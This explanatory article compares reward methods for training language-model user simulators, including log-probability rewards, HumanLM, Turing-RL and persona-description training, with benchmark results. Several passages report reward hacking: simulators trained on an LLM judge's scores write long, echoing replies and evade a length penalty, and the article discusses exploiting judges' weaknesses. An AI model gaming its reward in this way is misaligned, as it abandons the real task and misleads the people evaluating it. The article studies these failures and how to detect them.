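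They also let some versions reason before replying. Nobody had recorded the speakers' thoughts, so there was no real reasoning to copy. In the log-probability version, the model wrote its own reasoning *z*, and the reward was

$$\log P(y\mid x,z)$$

where *x* is the conversation so far and *y* is the real reply. Reasoning that makes the real reply more probable therefore becomes more common. The average of this reward can't exceed the log-probability of the reply itself. For example, if two equally likely lines of reasoning give the real reply probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02, its overall probability is 0.11, with a logarithm of −2.2, while the average reward is −2.8. Raising the average reward raises this lower limit.

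Two annotators then compared generated replies with real ones in 100 conversations and chose the more natural and appropriate reply. If the imitation were perfect, they would choose the generated reply about half the time.

| Training | Log-probability of real replies, per token | Wins against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability reward, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
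| Judge's reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but neither of the models trained on those scores won a single comparison. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving in the intended way. The models wrote very long replies, repeated what the other speaker had just said, and put several alternative replies in brackets. When Gandhi and colleagues added a reward based on length, the models learned other ways to raise their scores.

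The judge was the same 3-billion-parameter model that they were training. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use for training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against weak judges than against judges in general. It also used no personas or histories, so it measured whether a reply sounded natural but not whether it sounded like a particular person.

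### One person, many possible reviews

A model gets the highest average log-probability by spreading its probability over possible reviews as Dana would. This weakens the usual objection to rewarding a match, which is that her real review is only one of many she might have written. Suppose Dana would complain about the kettle's beep on 60% of days and about its lid on the other 40%. A model that gives the two complaints those probabilities has an average log-probability of −0.67 over many such days. A model that gives them 90% and 10% has a lower average, −0.98.

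A similarity reward has the opposite effect, because it favours a simulated Dana who always makes her most common complaint. If a review scores 1 for making the same complaint as the real one and 0 otherwise, always complaining about the beep scores 0.60 on average, while varying the complaint as Dana does scores only 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²). Using the same reward for every simulated customer would add to homogenisation.

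Log-probability has a different weakness because it counts every token. "Beeps like a lorry reversing" makes one complaint in five words, so much of the training goes into phrasing. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained this way learns a user's emojis and favourite words before the user's opinions. In their tests, supervised fine-tuning produced replies that had the right tone but were too long and often took the opposite side from the real user.

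### HumanLM and the points behind the words

Wu and colleagues reward agreement on "latent states", short descriptions of the belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or communication style behind a reply. For Dana's kettle review, the stance might be "lukewarm", the emotion "mild irritation" and the communication style "gives a measurement, then a dry comparison".

HumanLM is a March 2026 system based on Qwen3-8B. During training, the model sometimes writes a full reply and sometimes describes only one kind of state. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, compares several attempts side by side and scores how well each fits the real reply. In the test, the model reasons about the states and then writes the reply.

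The separate scores are meant to show the model which part of its attempt to change, which a single score for the finished review wouldn't do. Suppose one attempt has Dana's stance but the wrong emotion, and another has the right emotion but the wrong stance. Both might earn 0.5 if only the finished review were scored.

To test HumanLM, Wu and colleagues built Humanual, a benchmark with 216,000 responses by 26,000 people. It covers news comments, book reviews, personal dilemmas, political blogs, chats with assistants and work emails. The book section has 40,000 Amazon reviews by 209 frequent customers. Claude Haiku 4.5 summarized up to 20 of each customer's earliest reviews into a profile. To judge the results, it also picked out one to three key points in each real review and scored how well the generated review matched them. These are the scores for books, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

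| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| HumanLM | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 13.6 |
| Fine-tuned on real reviews and invented reasoning | 13.4 |
| Rewarded for the review only | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with reasoning | 12.8 |
| Rewarded for the review only, with reasoning | 12.8 |

HumanLM scored 36% higher than the next best model and was the only trained model that beat the untrained one. Its score of 18.5 is still low, but it's hard to say how low because the comparisons didn't include another customer's review of the same book as a baseline.

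On books, HumanLM's output scored 29.5 for agreement with the real reviews, averaged over the six kinds of state. This was barely above the 29.4 for the model that had reasoned but been rewarded only for its reviews. HumanLM did better on values, stance and communication style but worse on beliefs, goals and emotions. Better states may explain its advantage on Reddit dilemmas, where the averages were 35.5 and 33.4, but they don't obviously explain its gain on books.

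In the book test, the books were new to the model, but all the customers had contributed reviews to the training data, roughly 170 each on average. In the news experiments by Romanova and colleagues, a system's apparent personalization shrank when it was tested on new people, and the same could happen here.

The states are also somewhat circular, because a judge infers them from the reply they are supposed to explain. *MIMESIS* (2026), from October, describes a simulator trained partly on the reasons users themselves gave for sending a message. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but their accounts are at least evidence from outside the reply.

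Wu and colleagues also asked people to judge simulations of themselves, which few studies do. Each participant answered questions about their values and style, wrote a response to a Reddit post about a personal dilemma, and compared it with three simulated versions. Participants rated HumanLM's version the most similar 41.4% of the time, against 30.6% for the untrained model with reasoning and 27.9% for the model rewarded only for its replies. Choosing at random would give 33.3%. The differences in similarity ratings were statistically significant.

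*HumanLM* reports 111 participants, but its conference abstract reports 37. Since 111 is three times 37, the larger figure may count responses instead of people. If so, the evidence is weaker than the significance tests suggest. The participants also compared only simulations of themselves. A simulation of someone else might have seemed just as similar, since many people would give similar advice about a family quarrel.

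A later experiment makes that possibility more likely. In *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators*, Choi removed each line of the users' profiles with a probability of 90%. HumanLM kept 84% of its score on the Reddit dilemmas, while a version trained with parts of the profiles randomly hidden kept 92%. That version also scored 15% higher than the original when it had the full profiles.

Choi presents this as robustness, which is useful when a new customer has written little. But if removing most of the profile barely changes the score, most of the score can't depend on what was removed. Rerunning the test with other people's profiles would show how much of the score depends on using the right person's profile.

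### Turing-RL and the reply that passes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use the objection about many possible replies to argue against both kinds of matching. Their method, Turing-RL, dates from June 2026. An LLM judge sees a user's history and two replies to the same message, one real and one generated, and tries to tell which is real. It gives a score *s* from 1 (the real one is clearly the user's) to 7 (the generated one is). The reward is

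$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

where min(*s*, 5) is the smaller of *s* and 5. A score of 3 earns (3 − 1)/6 = 0.33, and a score of 5 earns (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A score of 7 counts as a 5 and also earns 0.67, where without the cap it would earn 1.

Wang and colleagues added the cap because of reward hacking in their early experiments. A reply that the judge rates as far more convincing than the user's own probably exploits a weakness in the judge. Training compares four attempts at each reply, so if they score 3, 5, 5 and 7, the cap leaves the 7 with no advantage over the two 5s.

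Even with the cap, the model has an incentive to overshoot. A score of 4 means that the judge can't tell the replies apart, which is the aim, but it earns a reward of only 0.50. The model earns more if its reply seems slightly more like the user than the user's own reply does. The reward also doesn't encourage variety. If complaints about the beep convince the judge a little more often than complaints about the lid, the best strategy is again to complain about the beep every time.

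The simulator was Qwen3-8B and the training judge was the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Wang and colleagues tested the simulator on chats with AI assistants and on Reddit discussions, simulating people who were not in the training data. They then recruited 360 participants, who read a user's history and judged which of two replies, one real and one generated, that user had written. The table shows how often they chose the generated reply, with margins of error of 0.05 to 0.06.

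| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | .49 | .41 |
| Similarity reward | .50 | .52 |
| Turing reward | .57 | .50 |

Wang and colleagues treat a higher score as better, but a perfect imitation would score .50. On Reddit, the Turing reward and the similarity reward each raised the simulator's score from .41 to that level. On chat, the fine-tuned model was already there, and the Turing reward took it past .50, meaning that participants picked the imitation more often than the real user's message.

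One possible reason is that real people are less predictable than their histories suggest. In one example from the chats, the real user changed the subject, while every simulator stayed on the topic of the assistant's previous answer. A reply that stays on topic may look more authentic than the real one. An LLM judge scored Turing-RL's chat messages higher than the real messages on how well they fit the conversation and the user.

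A win rate near .50 can also mean that the participants were poor judges. Wang and colleagues compared them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 users from each dataset, taking the majority vote of about six people for each user. Sonnet identified the real reply more often in most cases, though the two were about equal on Turing-RL's chat messages. The comparison favours Sonnet somewhat, because the researchers left out cases where it gave a neutral 4, while the participants had to choose every time. Even so, some of the imitations that fooled people probably differed detectably from the real replies.

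The participants did not know the users. A useful control would replace the generated reply with a real reply by another person. If participants chose that person's reply 45% of the time, a 50% win rate for the generated reply would be weak evidence that it resembled the particular user.

By Sonnet's scores, two larger models without the training, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B (the training judge), were only slightly more convincing than the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. Both tended to write long, heavily qualified replies that read like an assistant's. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) reports that better assistants make worse simulated users. Developers train assistants to give thorough, well-organized answers, but real users often write carelessly and add details as they go. The training judge's poor result fits the earlier finding that a model can recognize a person's writing without being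 able to produce it.

When a summary replaced the user's history, Turing-RL remained about as convincing, but its replies were less similar in content to the real ones. The summary covered the user's verbal habits and how much they usually wrote, which seems to have been enough to convince the judge.

The dispute over rewards is unresolved because nobody has compared the strongest version of each approach. Wang and colleagues found that a log-probability reward did worse than theirs, but for stability they left out the part of Gandhi and colleagues' method that directly trains the model to produce the real reply. They adapted their similarity reward from HumanLM but did not include training on separate states. Their evaluation also used the same kind of judgement as their reward, though with a different model as judge.

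### Training the description instead

A developer can train the model that writes the simulator's persona instead of the simulator itself. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, from October 2026, describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way for chats with AI assistants. The model reads a real conversation and writes two descriptions, one of what the user wanted and one of how the user behaves. A simulator uses them to hold a new conversation, and a judge compares the new conversation with the real one and explains what the descriptions missed. The model revises its descriptions, then trains to write the improved version on the first attempt.

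With GPT-5.4 mini as both simulator and judge, the trained model's descriptions scored 4.95 out of 10 for fidelity, compared with 3.90 for GPT-5.5's and 3.41 for the untrained model's. Descriptions from a model trained on the judge's numerical score alone scored only 3.57, perhaps because a number doesn't indicate what is missing.

Training made the descriptions more concrete. "Goal-oriented", for example, might become a statement that the user adds requirements one at a time. For Dana, the equivalent would be replacing "values accuracy" with "checks the stated figure against a measurement before praising it".

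These fidelity scores come from recreating the conversation that the description was based on, so the researchers also ran a wrong-user control with 147 people. They kept the description of the task and changed the description of behaviour. Describing a random stranger's behaviour made the simulation more faithful than leaving out the description of behaviour. A description of the right person, drawn from a different conversation, improved it modestly further. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the simulator behave like a user instead of an assistant.

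The same 147 people took part in the four-way recognition test mentioned earlier, in which GPT-5.4 mini matched conversations by the same person 44.2% of the time. It was right 51.0% of the time when it read the trained model's descriptions of behaviour instead, and 38.8% of the time with the untrained model's descriptions. The gain over full conversations is ten people, so it could be partly luck. But nobody had trained the describing model for this test, so the result is better evidence that it had learned something specific to each person than a higher score from the training judge would be.

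### The person or the judge

Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator may learn to exploit its judge's weaknesses. If a judge is too easily convinced by dry jokes, a simulated Dana and a simulated Marcus will both score well by ending every review with one, even if the real Marcus has never made a joke. The score would then measure how well the simulator satisfies the judge, as with the style checklists in *PersonalBench*.

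The simplest check is to use a different judge for the final test. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini as the judge in training and Claude Haiku 4.5 in testing, and on political blogs Gemini 3 Pro also ranked HumanLM first. Changing the judge should expose tricks that work on only one judge, but it is less likely to expose a weakness that language models share, such as a preference for replies that cover every point.

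It is safer to test with a different kind of measure, such as an authorship model that played no part in training, or to ask the customers themselves. The log-probability of real held-out reviews is easy to compute and can serve as a warning sign, since it fell sharply in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment while the judge's scores were rising. A fall doesn't prove reward hacking, though, because a simulator that has converged on one good way to write as Dana will also give a low probability to the other things she might have said.

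None of these checks can show whether the simulator has learned to write like Dana in particular or just like a customer. To find out, the tester needs to use people who were left out of training and run the similar-customer control from the rebuilt kettle test before and after training.

| What the simulator has learned | Training judge's score | Independent measure | Gap between own and similar customer's history |
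|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's weaknesses | Rises | Stays level or falls | Stays level |
| How customers write | Rises | Rises | Stays level |
| How to use a person's history | Rises | Rises | Widens |

Suppose that before training, an independent judge accepts 20% of the simulated reviews as the right person's when the simulator has that person's history, and 18% when it has a similar customer's. If training raises these figures to 45% and 43%, the reviews are much more convincing, but the person's own history still adds only two percentage points. If training raises them to 45% and 25%, the gap has grown to 20 points, and the simulator has learned to use what sets Dana apart from other home bakers.
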